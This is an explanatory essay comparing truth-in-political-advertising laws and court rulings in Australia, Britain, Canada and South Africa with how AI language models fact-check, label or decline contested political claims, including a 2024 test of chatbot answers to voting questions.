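# Political falsity in court and in AI systems: what truth-in-political-advertising rulings teach about machines judging political claims

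## The laws on false political advertising and the AI tasks compared with them

A truth-in-political-advertising law penalises or corrects false factual claims in election advertising. Most democracies forbid only a few narrow falsehoods, such as lies about how to fill in a ballot paper, and leave the rest to opponents, journalists and voters. The state of South Australia has had a general law since 1985, so its officials have had to decide, often in the last weeks of a campaign, whether a sentence on a flyer or in a television advertisement was wrong enough to act on.

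People now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to handle much the same claims. A voter asks whether a claim about hospital closures is true, a social media company uses a model to attach warnings to posts, and a campaign worker asks one to draft a leaflet. These tasks differ in important ways from a commissioner's or a judge's, but commissioners and judges began assessing such claims much earlier and had to give reasons for their decisions.

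### The bodies that decide

In South Australia, the Electoral Commissioner, the independent official who also runs the state's elections, makes the first decision. The commissioner can ask an advertiser to put things right, but only the Supreme Court can compel it to. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the self-governing territory around Canberra, adopted nearly the same arrangement in a 2020 law that took effect in July 2021. At the first general election under that law, in October 2024, the territory's commissioner upheld one complaint, against a Labor advertisement that attributed to the Liberal deputy leader, Leanne Castley, the words "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". The Monash University law scholar Yee-Fui Ng (2025) said in evidence for the territory parliament's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* that Castley's real position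 was that abortion should not be readily available on request.

The United Kingdom has no official with that job. Its Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and a defeated candidate or a voter can bring a petition after the election. Two judges, sitting as an election court, then hear evidence much as in any trial. If they find that the winner broke the rule, the winner loses the seat.

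Until a federal court struck down Ohio's law on false campaign statements in 2014, a state elections commission with members from both main parties heard complaints that a campaign statement was knowingly or recklessly false. The commission could refer a case to a prosecutor.

New Zealand leaves much of the work of regulating political advertisements to the advertising industry. Advertisers, agencies and media companies fund the Advertising Standards Authority, whose complaints board applies an industry code to all advertisements, including political ones, but allows more latitude for advocacy. The board cannot fine anyone. When it upholds a complaint, it asks the advertiser to withdraw or change the advertisement, and media companies in the scheme stop carrying it.

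The choice of body also affects the timing, the remedy and the amount of proof required. A commission or an industry board can act during the campaign, with a mild remedy and after a fairly quick review of the evidence. An election court rules after the vote and can overturn the result, so it has reason to take longer and demand more proof.

### Section 113 and the course of a complaint

Under section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act 1985, an advertiser commits an offence if an electoral advertisement makes a factual claim (in the Act's words, "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact") and the claim is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". A statement purports to be one of fact if an ordinary reader would take it as reporting a fact rather than an opinion, inference, prediction or promise. It must be both inaccurate and misleading, so the offence may not cover a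 correct figure chosen to deceive or a wrong date that misleads nobody. The words "to a material extent" exclude trivial errors.

The rule also covers advertisements only. The Act defines these as advertisements containing matter "calculated to affect the result of an election", in any medium, and they must carry the name and address of whoever authorised them. An explainer in The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws* (2026) stresses this limit: the section applies only to officially authorised advertisements. A minister who makes the same false claim in a radio interview is outside it. (The Point is a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws in the rest of the country.)

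According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's current guidance, the maximum penalty is A$5,000 for an individual and A$25,000 for a company or other corporate body.

Suppose a party posts a flyer stating that the government has closed four country hospitals, when it has closed one. An elector complains to the commission. The commissioner has to work through the elements of the section: whether the flyer is an electoral advertisement, whether the sentence reports a fact, whether it is wrong, and whether the error matters. The sentence about hospitals reports a fact, but if the flyer also said that the government "has abandoned the country", that line probably would not, and a complaint about it would fail on that element.

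Legal advice is sought at this stage because the elements are legal tests and the advertiser may dispute any of them. The ACT Electoral Commission follows a similar procedure and describes this step in its public guidance. A complainant must identify the disputed words and supply detailed evidence. The commissioner may question either side and, in more complex cases, seek external advice before forming a view.

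If the South Australian commissioner is satisfied that the flyer breaches the section, the commissioner can ask the party to withdraw it from further publication, to publish a retraction in words the commissioner specifies, or to do both. If the party refuses, the commissioner can apply to the Supreme Court for an order to the same effect, and the court must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of proof in criminal trials. Prosecution for the offence is separate, and a court setting the penalty takes into account how the advertiser responded to the request.

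Few disputes reach court. Ng, who interviewed politicians, party officials and electoral commissioners, found that South Australian parties generally do what the commissioner asks. In practice, then, an administrator working to a campaign timetable usually decides whether a political claim is false, and the possibility of going to court serves mostly as a threat.

### The newer offence on AI-generated depictions

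Section 113 predates synthetic video by decades. South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* added section 115B, which bans distributing an artificially generated electoral advertisement that depicts a real person doing something they did not do. Written consent from the person depicted is a defence, unless that person is under 17, has a cognitive impairment, or consented because of duress or deception. Section 115C requires a statement on AI-generated electoral advertisements generally. In radio and video advertisements, a voice must speak the statement clearly for at least three seconds, and in video it must also stay on screen throughout. The maximum penalties are A$5,000 for individuals and A$10,000 for corporate bodies. As under section 113, the commissioner first makes a request, and the Supreme Court can then make an order on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The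 Indian Sun's *Deepfakes and Robocalls outlawed ahead of SA's 2026 election* (2025) reported that the government presented the reforms as a safeguard for the March 2026 state election.

Under section 113, the commissioner has to decide whether a statement misleads to a material extent. For the new offence in section 115B, it is enough that the real person never did the thing shown. The section has no exception for satire, so a clip that no viewer would believe could still breach it. It covers only sound and images, so if a party prints a paragraph that a language model wrote, the paragraph falls under section 113 like any other.

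### Where other Australian parliaments stand

Australia had a federal law of this kind in 1983–84, but Parliament repealed it within months. The next serious attempt by a government was the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024*, which the Labor government introduced on 18 November 2024. It borrowed South Australia's test, "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", and extended it to altered images and audio of candidates. A new Electoral Communications Panel inside the Australian Electoral Commission, chaired by a retired Federal Court judge, would have decided cases with at least three members on each. The House of Representatives never voted on the bill, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 28 March 2025.

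Accounts differ on why the bill failed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed a lack of support from the Coalition, the main conservative opposition. The Australia Institute (2025) called that disappointing, since voters in 2022 had also elected a large crossbench in favour of integrity reforms. McKay, in *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation*, reports that the government dropped the bill after citing the electoral commission's fear for its reputation for impartiality. Both explanations may be true. The government had nevertheless agreed that such laws would strengthen the integrity of elections in its official response to an inquiry, which AAP quotes in *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*.

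Members outside the major parties have kept proposing laws. Senator David Pocock reintroduced the lapsed bill in 2025 as a private bill. In June 2026 the independent MP Zali Steggall tabled a different proposal. *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'* (George, 2026) describes its main features as an independent standards board with power to order corrections and removals, penalties of up to A$300,000, and compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Taking the decision away from the electoral commission is meant to meet the objection about impartiality. The two polls that supporters cite found 89 and 70 per cent in favour, so public opinion does not look like the obstacle, though both polls come from groups pressing for reform.

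New South Wales, the most populous state, has banned political deepfakes but has no general law against misleading political claims. Its parliament passed the deepfake ban, which applies during election periods, in March 2026. It was the second in Australia after South Australia's, according to Biometric Update's *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*. A petition with 31,537 signatures forced a debate on a general law on 12 November 2026, but neither Labor nor the Coalition committed to legislating before the 2027 election, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026). The Labor minister Jenny Aitchison pointed to a 2024 committee report on the practical difficulties, and to the deepfake ban.

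During the election period, this part of the law bars a New South Wales party from publishing a fabricated video of the premier announcing a secret tax, but not from printing a leaflet that says the premier has planned one. Legislators have evidently found it easier to ban fabricated footage than false claims, perhaps because showing that a person never said something on camera does not require interpreting a policy document.

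### Three tasks for a language model

Three of the things a language model can do with a contested political claim come closest to the work of the bodies above.

A fact-check gives a verdict on a claim, with evidence and reasons. For example, Steggall's campaign website stated that "It's perfectly legal to lie in a political ad". In the human fact-check *Zali Steggall says it's 'perfectly legal' to lie in political advertisements*, experts said that no catch-all federal law prevented such lies, though existing laws might apply in narrow circumstances. A model might answer that the claim is broadly right for federal elections and wrong for South Australian ones, and cite section 113.

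A label is a short marking, such as "false" or "missing context", that is attached to a claim and leaves it visible. A model might put only the words "missing context" under a post that repeats Steggall's sentence, so the reader would learn that something is wrong with the sentence but not what it is.

A model refuses when it declines to answer a question about a political claim or to produce text containing the claim. For example, it would be refusing if a campaign worker asked for a leaflet built around the sentence that Labor wrongly attributed to Castley and the model would not write it. Abstention is easily confused with refusal. A model abstains when it tells the user that the available evidence does not support a verdict but still reports that evidence.

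Fact-checks and labels have rough equivalents in a commissioner's findings and published retractions. Refusal to write has no close equivalent under section 113, because the commissioner acts on an advertisement that already exists. A model that refuses to draft a leaflet intervenes before anyone publishes it, and usually without a complaint.

### Four differences between a model and a regulator

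Part of the case for requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt is that a conviction may follow. Nobody is fined because a chatbot called a claim false, so it seems a model could make that judgment on weaker evidence than a court needs. This reasoning is weaker when a company uses the model's label to hide a post, or when a model's refusal leaves a candidate without a leaflet.

A model also receives all kinds of text. By the time a South Australian complaint is decided, the law has excluded speeches, interviews, jokes and arguments between neighbours, leaving an advertisement with a responsible person's name on it. A chatbot user may paste in any of these, sometimes with no sign of where the text came from or whether its author meant it seriously.

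The commissioner starts from a complaint but can ask the advertiser for a response, and the ACT commission asks for evidence before it starts investigating. A chatbot usually has only one user's wording of the claim. It may be able to search the web, but the party that made the claim isn't notified and has no chance to produce a document supporting it.

The laws and the AI tasks also differ in the volume of claims to be judged. The ACT parties and candidates whom Ng interviewed recalled only a handful of complaints in the 2024 campaign, few enough for an official to read every disputed advertisement closely. A widely used model may face millions of questions about politics. If it judged a million claims and got 2 per cent of them wrong, it would issue 20,000 wrong verdicts. Many of those could be the same mistake repeated, because every user is dealing with the same model.

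## Which kinds of political falsehood the laws reach

Election laws treat a falsehood differently depending on its subject. A leaflet that gives the wrong closing time for the polls misinforms people about how to vote. One that accuses a candidate of taking bribes makes a claim about personal character or conduct. The flyer that said the government had closed four hospitals, when it had closed one, misstates the government's policy and record. Campaigns are mostly fought over claims of this last kind, which most election laws do not cover.

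*How and Why to Regulate False Political Advertising in Australia* (Hill, Douglass and Baltutis, 2022) found only two working laws that covered false political advertising, in South Australia and the ACT. The other states and the Northern Territory had similar-looking provisions, but these generally protected only "the casting of a vote", a phrase that the High Court, the country's highest court, read narrowly in 1981.

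### Casting a vote and choosing a candidate

The 1981 case, *Evans v Crichton-Browne*, arose from the 1980 federal election. John Evans, a Senate candidate in Western Australia for the Australian Democrats, a minor party, petitioned against the election of a Liberal, Noel Crichton-Browne. The Liberal Party had claimed that Democrat senators voted with Labor eight times out of ten and had missed 52 of 192 votes, and that a vote for the Democrats could give Labor control of the Senate. Evans relied on a section of the federal electoral act that banned any "untrue or incorrect statement" likely to mislead an elector "in or in relation to the casting of his vote".

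Counsel for a petitioner in a related case argued that casting a vote includes the mental decision behind it. The High Court disagreed, holding that the words cover recording or expressing a political judgment but not forming it. Evans therefore lost on the meaning of the section, and the court never had to decide whether the Liberal claims were true.

The court's examples show how far "casting" extends. An advertisement might tell people to mark the ballot in a way that makes it invalid, or give the wrong polling hours, so that someone in a remote district arrives too late. It might also tell a party's supporters to vote for a candidate who in fact belongs to a rival party. In each case the voter has already made a choice, and the falsehood stops it from taking effect.

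Hill and colleagues call this distinction arbitrary, because people form and express a preference in closely connected steps. They quote a former Victorian electoral commissioner, Steve Tully, who thought the ruling "may have contributed to a feeling that anything goes". There is also a reasonable case for the distinction. Partisans disagree about what is misleading, and a judge who settles those disagreements becomes a participant in the campaign, unlike one who corrects false polling hours.

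### Signs that imitated the electoral commission

A harder case for the distinction came on polling day in May 2019, when signs in Chinese appeared outside polling places in two Melbourne seats, Chisholm and Kooyong. The signs used the purple and white of the Australian Electoral Commission and described putting a 1 beside the Liberal candidate as the "correct" or "right" way to vote. Only very small script at the bottom showed who had authorised them. A Chisholm voter and a defeated Kooyong candidate petitioned to overturn the results.

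In the Federal Court of Australia's *Garbett v Liu* (2019), Simon Frost, the acting state director of the Liberal Party, accepted in cross-examination that he meant the signs he had authorised to look like the commission's. The wording was partly an accident, because Frost had asked for "To make your vote count" and this became a statement about correctness in translation.

The winning candidates and the electoral commission, whose branding the signs had copied, argued that the signs merely encouraged people to choose the Liberals, which would put them outside the section under *Evans*. The judges rejected this argument, but only for some of the signs. A sign that called a Liberal vote "right" was ordinary persuasion among other party posters, but beside one of the commission's banners it conveyed that a valid vote had to be a Liberal vote and that the commission had instructed electors to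 cast one. Neither message concerned political choice. The judges found that at least 16 of the 42 polling places in Chisholm and 11 of the 37 in Kooyong had signs close enough to the commission's to mislead electors.

The judges left open whether the law covered the sign if an elector took it as advice from the commission to prefer the Liberals, with no suggestion that other votes were invalid. They were inclined to call that a trick rather than political debate. But they recognised that ruling this way might qualify *Evans*, which perhaps only the High Court should do, and they decided the case without settling the question.

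A sign broke the law if it had a "real chance" of misleading an elector, even a gullible one. But to overturn an election, the petitioners had to show a real chance that the signs had affected the result, which would have taken 546 switched votes in Chisholm and 5,644 in Kooyong. The judges dismissed both petitions because they thought a handful of voters at most would have felt bound to obey an instruction so foreign to Australian elections.

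According to an update to *The Chisholm and Kooyong Signs Challenges* (Bonham, 2019), the court later declined to report Frost to the High Court because it lacked the material to decide whether he had the state of mind that the offence requires. The Australian Electoral Commission has since responded with a fact sheet, *Purple campaign signage*, urging campaigners to avoid purple and anything else that could seem to imitate its branding.

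### The federal law that tried to cover everything

In 1983, two years after *Evans*, the federal Parliament banned a much wider class of falsehood. Section 161(2) applied to any electoral advertisement containing a statement that was "untrue" and was, or was likely to be, "misleading or deceptive". The statement could concern polling hours, a candidate's private life or the budget. An individual who broke the rule faced a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison.

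Australia had tried something similar once before, in a wartime regulation of November 1917 that prohibited false statements of fact likely to affect electors' judgment in that year's vote on conscription. Hill and colleagues cite a newspaper report from February 1918 that named seven people charged under it, including the premier of Queensland, Thomas Ryan. All seven had their cases dismissed.

The 1983 law did not last long enough to produce a case. The parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Electoral Reform, whose report had prompted the law, reviewed it in 1984 and recommended repeal. The committee's main difficulty was with the word "statement", which the High Court had observed in *Evans* could cover opinions, beliefs and intentions as well as facts. If the word was as broad in the new section, a court might have to rule on whether a prediction about an opponent's tax plans was "untrue".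 The committee also noticed that, because the law covered only advertisements that were both untrue and misleading, a party could deceive people with a figure that was literally accurate.

Other objections were practical. Newspapers and broadcasters might refuse political advertisements for fear of liability. Candidates could seek an injunction (a court order stopping publication), and the committee expected some to do so for publicity. The attorney-general, Gareth Evans (not the Evans in the case), suggested limiting the section to false statements of present fact. The committee replied that even then the law would punish "the party with poor legal advice" instead of the party that meant to deceive.

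Parliament repealed the provision in October 1984, before it had applied to any federal election, so the committee's objections were forecasts. Some were good, particularly those about opinions and predictions, but no judge had yet struggled with the section and no newspaper had had to refuse an advertisement under it during an election. Senator Michael Macklin, an Australian Democrat who dissented from the report, pointed out that courts already separate fact from opinion in defamation cases.

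South Australia's parliament took the narrower course that the federal committee had rejected. Section 113, passed in 1985, differs from the federal provision in ways that answer the committee fairly closely:

| Federal provision, 1983 | Section 113, 1985 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Any "statement" | A "statement purporting to be a statement of fact" | Leaves out opinions and predictions |
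| "Untrue" | "Inaccurate" | Avoids asking a court to pronounce on political truth |
| No threshold of seriousness | "To a material extent" | Leaves out trivial errors |
| Electoral advertisements | Electoral advertisements, as the Act defines them | Keeps speeches and interviews outside the offence |

The restriction to statements of fact matters most, because it excludes the kind of statement that worried the committee most. Replacing "untrue" with "inaccurate" probably changes less than it seems to, since somebody still has to find that the statement is wrong. The federal ban had also applied only to advertisements, so South Australia's limit to advertisements, usually counted as a fourth change, mostly made an existing boundary firmer. The law may still miss accurate figures that deceive, a gap the committee had noticed, because section 113 still requires a statement to be both inaccurate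 and misleading.

### Personal character in British law

British law, by contrast, bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct if they are made to affect the candidate's election, unless the speaker believed them on reasonable grounds. The ban dates from 1895 and is now section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983. It does not cover false claims about a candidate's politics, however damaging.

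The leading modern case began in Oldham East and Saddleworth, near Manchester, where Labour's Phil Woolas won by 103 votes in May 2010. His Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, petitioned over statements in three election leaflets. An election court found that three of the statements were false and fell within the section: that Watkins had sought the support of Muslims who advocated violence, that he had refused to condemn extremists who threatened Woolas, and that he had broken a promise to live in the constituency. The court declared the election void.

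Woolas asked the High Court to review the legal test. In *R (Woolas) v The Parliamentary Election Court* (2010), three judges upheld the outcome but corrected part of the election court's reasoning. The election court had assumed that one statement could attack a candidate's personal and political character at once. The High Court held that a statement "cannot be both", so a court must decide which kind it is.

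Under that test, the claim that Watkins had broken a promise was political. It implied that he was untrustworthy, but only about where a candidate lives, which the judges treated as part of his political position. They also foresaw that if breaking a promise counted as personal conduct, a court would have to ask why a politician had abandoned a pledge on housing, and whether party pressure excused it.

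The law did cover the statements about violence. If the leaflet had claimed only that Watkins was courting the extremist vote, the judges would have called it political exaggeration. But it also said that these extremists advocated violence against Woolas, which portrayed Watkins as willing to condone crime. Those two findings were enough to keep the election void and to bar Woolas from the House of Commons for three years.

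The judges explained the boundary partly by saying that Parliament trusted voters to discount wild claims about a candidate's politics. Voters are less likely to recognise a lie about a candidate's family or finances, and the candidate could hardly get a remedy from the ordinary courts during a campaign. The judges also took into account that section 106 applies to careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones, so a wider reading would have made ordinary political argument risky.

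The test can still produce odd results. An accusation of corruption in office is personal because it alleges a crime. In a Scottish case from 1979, a claim that an MP had not collected his mail counted as political. A judge suggested in 1896 that falsely saying a temperance candidate had drunk sherry would break the rule, although drinking sherry is not wrong in itself. Watkins's counsel, Helen Mountfield, argued that the personal–political distinction might be illusory and proposed asking whether a statement was about the individual candidate or about a party or group. The High Court of Justice rejected her proposal because it would have brought the criticism about uncollected mail within the section.

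Judges have continued to apply the distinction even when a falsehood was clearly proved. Edwards Duthie Shamash's case note *False statements about politics will not void an election* describes a petition in which the winner's leaflet contained a false statement about an opponent. The election stood because the statement concerned the opponent's political conduct.

In the 2015 Scottish case of Alistair Carmichael, the court found that the politician had lied but still dismissed the petition. Carmichael was the Liberal Democrat Secretary of State for Scotland when a newspaper published a leaked government memo, which said that Nicola Sturgeon, the leader of the Scottish National Party, had privately said she would prefer a Conservative prime minister. Carmichael told a television interviewer that he had first heard of the memo from a journalist. After he narrowly held his seat, Orkney and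 Shetland, an official inquiry found that he had approved the leak.

Four constituents petitioned the election court, which accepted that section 106 could cover a candidate's false statement about himself. The court called what Carmichael had said in the interview a blatant lie and accepted that he had told it to help his own election. But the lie was about his knowledge of a political manoeuvre, and the judges were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that it concerned his personal character or conduct, so he kept his seat. The result might have been different if he had falsely claimed to be too honest ever to leak a document.

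The courts found that Woolas and Carmichael had both said things they did not believe in order to win. The cases differed in what the statements were about. The judges in Woolas's case said explicitly that the right to freedom of expression does not protect deliberate lies about a candidate's politics. So, at least for deliberate lies, the limit on section 106 was Parliament's choice and not a requirement of human rights law.

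### Canada's list of personal facts

Canada used to have a rule much like the British one. Section 91 of the Canada Elections Act prohibited knowingly false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. In 2018 Parliament replaced that phrase with a list. The section now covers false claims that a candidate, party leader or associated public figure has committed an offence, faces a charge or is under investigation. It also covers false claims about such a person's citizenship, place of birth, education, professional qualifications or membership of a group. (An Ontario court struck down the new version in 2021 over the speaker's knowledge of falsity, and Parliament then put the word "knowingly" back.)

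A list is more certain but covers less. A fabricated story about a candidate's cruelty to their family could have counted as a statement about personal character under the old wording, but it may match nothing on the list unless it alleges a crime. With the list, nobody has to decide whether a claim about a medical degree is personal or political. Most of the listed facts are also recorded by a university, a court or a professional body. The section still doesn't cover claims about policy, as in Britain.

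### What this means for voting questions put to a chatbot

Questions about voting usually have an authoritative answer, which makes this ordering useful for a language model. Legislation sets the polling hours and the valid ways to mark a ballot, and an electoral office publishes them, so a model can look up the rule, give it and name the office. Claims about policy and political records are harder to check, as the Liberal advertising in *Evans* shows. Parliamentary records could show how many votes the Democrat senators missed, but the claim that they sided with Labor eight times out of ten depends on which votes one counts. No record could establish in advance whether voting for them would give Labor control of the Senate.

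The reach of these laws shouldn't determine which claims a model checks, though. British law leaves political falsehoods alone mainly to protect debate and on the assumption that voters can see through them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a party's claim about hospital closures is true is trying to do that, and the answer doesn't stop the party from repeating the claim. The legal reasons for restraint apply more strongly when a company uses a model to remove posts.

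Whether a statement about voting is misleading can also depend on where it appears. The Chinese signs in Melbourne carried the same words everywhere, but they were lawful beside party posters and misleading beside the commission's banners. A model that receives only the translated text can't determine where a sign stood. It can still answer the question that matters to the voter, whether a vote for another party counts.

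AI companies have handled voting questions separately since at least the 2024 US election. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would direct people who asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of the states' chief election officials. Anthropic introduced a prompt offering American Claude users a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. Both arrangements refer users to a source that people keep up to date, so that they need not rely on what the model learned in training.

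A test from January of that year shows the kind of answers the companies were guarding against. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, put 26 questions that voters might ask to five leading models. Panels that included state and local election officials rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful. The testers used the models' developer interfaces, so the results do not measure the consumer chatbots, which had links to official sites. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the figures do not show how often chatbots make such mistakes now.

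When asked about registering to vote in Nevada, four of the five models wrongly said that registration closed weeks before election day. The state had allowed people to register at the polls since a 2019 change in the law. A voter who believed the answer might have stayed at home and lost the chance to vote, like the elector in the High Court's example in *Evans* who arrived too late.

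## Telling a statement of fact from an opinion, a prediction or a promise

South Australia's section 113 covers claims about policy and political records, which most election laws leave alone, but only when an advertisement presents them as fact. The section does not define a statement of fact, so judges have borrowed a test from defamation law. Courts in defamation cases have had to separate fact from opinion for well over a century, because the law allows a defence for damaging opinions that it doesn't allow for damaging falsehoods.

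### The test in Manock

The leading Australian authority is the High Court's decision in *Channel Seven Adelaide Pty Ltd v Manock* (2007), a dispute about a short television promotion. Colin Manock, a forensic pathologist, had given evidence for the prosecution when Henry Keogh was tried for murdering his fiancée. (A jury convicted Keogh in 1995, and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2014.) In March 2004 Channel Seven advertised a coming programme about the case. Manock's picture appeared behind the presenter, who announced "The new Keogh facts. The evidence they kept to themselves", and mentioned documents that didn't add up and evidence that changed from one court to the next. Manock sued, arguing that the promotion accused him of deliberately concealing evidence. The channel pleaded fair comment, a defence that protects honest opinions on matters of public interest, including foolish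 and offensive ones.

The defence works only if an ordinary viewer would recognise the words as opinion. A sentence phrased as a fact can be an opinion if it is plainly a conclusion from other facts the audience has, and a harsh evaluation can count as a statement of fact if the audience is given no facts to support it. According to an old textbook the judges quoted, a writer who accurately describes what a politician did and then calls the conduct disgraceful has given an opinion, but a writer who says only that the politician is guilty of disgraceful conduct has alleged a fact.

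The publication need not set out the underlying facts in full if it refers to them clearly, or if they are so well known that the audience already has them in mind. The facts are required so that readers can reject a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Without them, readers tend to assume that the writer has grounds for the conclusion.

Channel Seven lost. It was a question of fact whether new facts had emerged, whether Manock had held evidence back and whether testimony had changed, and the promotion presented the answers as revelations to come. The line about documents that didn't add up was closer to a judgment, but the channel had mixed it so closely with factual claims that viewers couldn't separate the two. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson pointed out that many people who saw the promotion would never watch the programme.

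Gleeson also took up counsel's remark that brief advertisements can be poorly suited to this defence, because it is hard to make an impact while showing that a claim is only an opinion. Most election advertisements are also brief, and a party that leaves out its grounds to save space increases the risk that a court will treat its slogan as a statement of fact.

A publisher sued for defamation has to prove that the words were comment. In election law, however, whoever alleges a breach has to prove that the advertisement contains a purported statement of fact, because there is no offence under section 113 without one.

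### "Soft on crime", with and without the quotations

Kris Hanna, an independent member of the South Australian parliament, lost his seat to Labor's Alan Sibbons in March 2010 and petitioned against the result. Labor had distributed four sets of leaflets that called Hanna soft on crime, on drugs and on "hoons" (reckless drivers), and printed excerpts from his parliamentary speeches beside these labels. One excerpt concerned his opposition to longer prison terms for violent offences. Hanna said the full speech gave a different impression, because he had opposed longer terms in the belief that they would do little to reduce crime.

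In *Hanna v Sibbons* (2010), Justice Ann Vanstone applied Gleeson's reasoning and found that Hanna was really disputing the conclusion Labor had drawn from the speeches. Readers had the quotations and could decide whether they justified the label "soft on crime", and the full speeches were in Hansard, the official record of debates. Vanstone therefore treated the label as an opinion, found none of the leaflets misleading and dismissed the petition.

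If Labor had printed only "Kris Hanna is soft on crime", readers would have had to assume that something in Hanna's record supported it. Under the test in *Manock*, a court could well have treated the phrase as a statement of fact. The judges in that case quoted an English judge who observed that words such as "untrustworthy" and "cruel" look like opinions but imply facts.

Even so, Hanna would have had to show that "soft on crime" was inaccurate, and it is hard to say what voting record would show that. Another judge might reasonably have dismissed the phrase on its own as a slogan. The accusation that Manock kept evidence to himself was much more definite.

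The quotations also have to be genuine, because an opinion gets this protection only if the facts it rests on are true. If Labor had invented the speech, the label would probably have lost its protection, and the invented words would themselves have been a false statement of fact. The ACT advertisement about Leanne Castley had roughly this problem, because the words it attributed to her did not match her position.

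Selective quotation is harder to deal with. Hanna complained that an accurate extract misrepresented his reasons, and few voters look up Hansard before an election. In *Manock* the judges considered how people actually watch television. Vanstone expected more of the public, although the people who received the leaflets at least had Hanna's words in front of them.

Some parties routinely print the evidence for their claims in their advertisements. Leigh Cox, campaign director of Independents for Canberra, told Ng that if the party said the government was letting Indigenous people down, it would put incarceration figures and other statistics underneath. Including the evidence makes the claim easier to defend as an opinion. The law doesn't seem to have led to this practice, though, since all the Canberra interviewees said they had not changed how they checked their advertisements.

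### Promises and predictions

*Featherston v Tully* (2002), another South Australian case, arose from a broken assurance. Peter Lewis, an independent candidate in the rural seat of Hammond, had denied that he would ever support a Labor government. The February 2002 election left neither major party with a majority, and Lewis then gave Labor the support it needed to govern. The challenge to his election failed. (The judgment also matters for its reading of "material extent".)

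A candidate's promise about how they will vote in the next parliament is neither accurate nor inaccurate when voters read it, because the candidate has not yet kept or broken it. But a denial like Lewis's also describes what the speaker intends at the time, and courts have long been willing to treat an intention as a fact. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 English case about a company prospectus, Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind was "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

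On Bowen's view, a candidate who has already decided to support Labor and denies it misstates a fact, but one who changes course after seeing the results does not. A later change of side doesn't prove what the candidate was thinking before the vote, so a petitioner would need other evidence of that. This test doesn't cover sincere promises that are later broken, though voters may care more about whether a promise holds than about whether it was sincere.

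Hill and colleagues note that truth-in-political-advertising laws generally leave out forecasts of what a policy would do if its sponsor won. But many forecasts also make a claim about the present. In April 2021 the Liberal Party distributed flyers saying that dozens of properties would need to be demolished "under Labor's plan" to extend the O-Bahn, Adelaide's guided busway. The demolitions were a prediction, but the flyers also implied that Labor already had a plan, and there was no evidence that it did. The electoral commissioner found the flyer inaccurate and misleading and requested a correction.

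### The text message about President Zuma's house

In March 2014, seven weeks before a general election, South Africa's main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, sent a text message to almost 1.6 million phones in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. The message said that "the Nkandla report shows how Zuma stole your money" to pay for a home costing R246 million. The Public Protector, who investigates government misconduct, had published the report the day before. It covered state spending on President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla and did not find that Zuma had committed theft.

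Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), went to court under a section of the Electoral Act that prohibits publishing "false information" to influence an election. A High Court judge decided that the message was an opinion. The Electoral Court unanimously decided that it was a false statement of fact and ordered the Democratic Alliance to text a retraction to the same phones. In *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ended the case by ruling seven to three for the Democratic Alliance, though the seven judges gave two different sets of reasons.

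Justice Raymond Zondo, for the three dissenters, relied on how an ordinary reader would understand the message. Someone who hears that a newspaper article shows how the accused killed his lover will assume that the article says he killed her. In the same way, people who received the message would have taken it to mean that the report had found that Zuma stole the money. If the party had written "An analysis of the Nkandla report shows", Zondo would have accepted that the conclusion was the party's own.

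The party also could not rely on the facts behind its supposed opinion. Most recipients would not have read a report published the previous day, and its findings weren't yet common knowledge. Zondo thought that the party could have included three or four of the findings in the message, bought a newspaper advertisement or waited three weeks. The most serious finding about Zuma, as Zondo read the report, was that he had failed to ask questions when he saw improvements that had nothing to do with security. The message was false because it presented this failure of leadership as theft.

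In a joint judgment, five judges read the message as an interpretation of a separate document. The message cited the report as its authority, the report was easy to obtain, and the spending at Nkandla was already a major news story. They thought "shows how" could mean "demonstrates", so a reasonable reader would not have expected to find the word "stole" in the report. Because they considered the message comment, they did not need to decide whether it was false.

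The penalties strongly influenced how the five judges read the section. A breach could lead to ten years in prison, and the Electoral Court could also reduce a party's votes or disqualify it. The judges held that a court must resolve any uncertainty about such a provision in favour of the person at risk of punishment. They also thought the section was mainly concerned with false statements about the practical running of an election, such as a report that a polling station had closed, and that opponents could answer other claims in public debate.

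Justice Johann van der Westhuizen, with one colleague, agreed that the message was lawful but rejected the sharp division between fact and opinion. The claim that a government "ruined our economy" sounds factual, yet people who agree on every statistic may disagree about it. Naming a source doesn't turn a claim into an opinion. Van der Westhuizen's example was a message saying that the Nkandla report "shows how Zuma is now living in Costa Rica", which would be false whatever source it mentioned. Similarly, a false warning that polling stations would close would still be false if a party wrote "In our opinion" in front of it.

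Van der Westhuizen proposed placing each statement on a continuum to decide how strictly to check it. He would ask whether the statement describes something easily falsified and poses a real danger of misleading voters. A claim that a candidate has died would be checked literally, while a claim that a candidate is "terrible" would hardly be checked at all. "Stole" falls between these, and people use it loosely to mean taking something that belongs to someone else. The report had found that public funds were misappropriated and that Zuma had benefited, so on this generous reading the message was not false.

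Eight of the ten judges agreed that the law did not cover opinions, but they disagreed about one sentence. This was mostly because they guessed differently about whether someone who received a text about a day-old report would take it as a summary of the findings or as a party's interpretation of them. Zondo's guess seems more realistic, but the joint judgment has a strong argument for giving the party the benefit of the doubt when the penalty could be prison.

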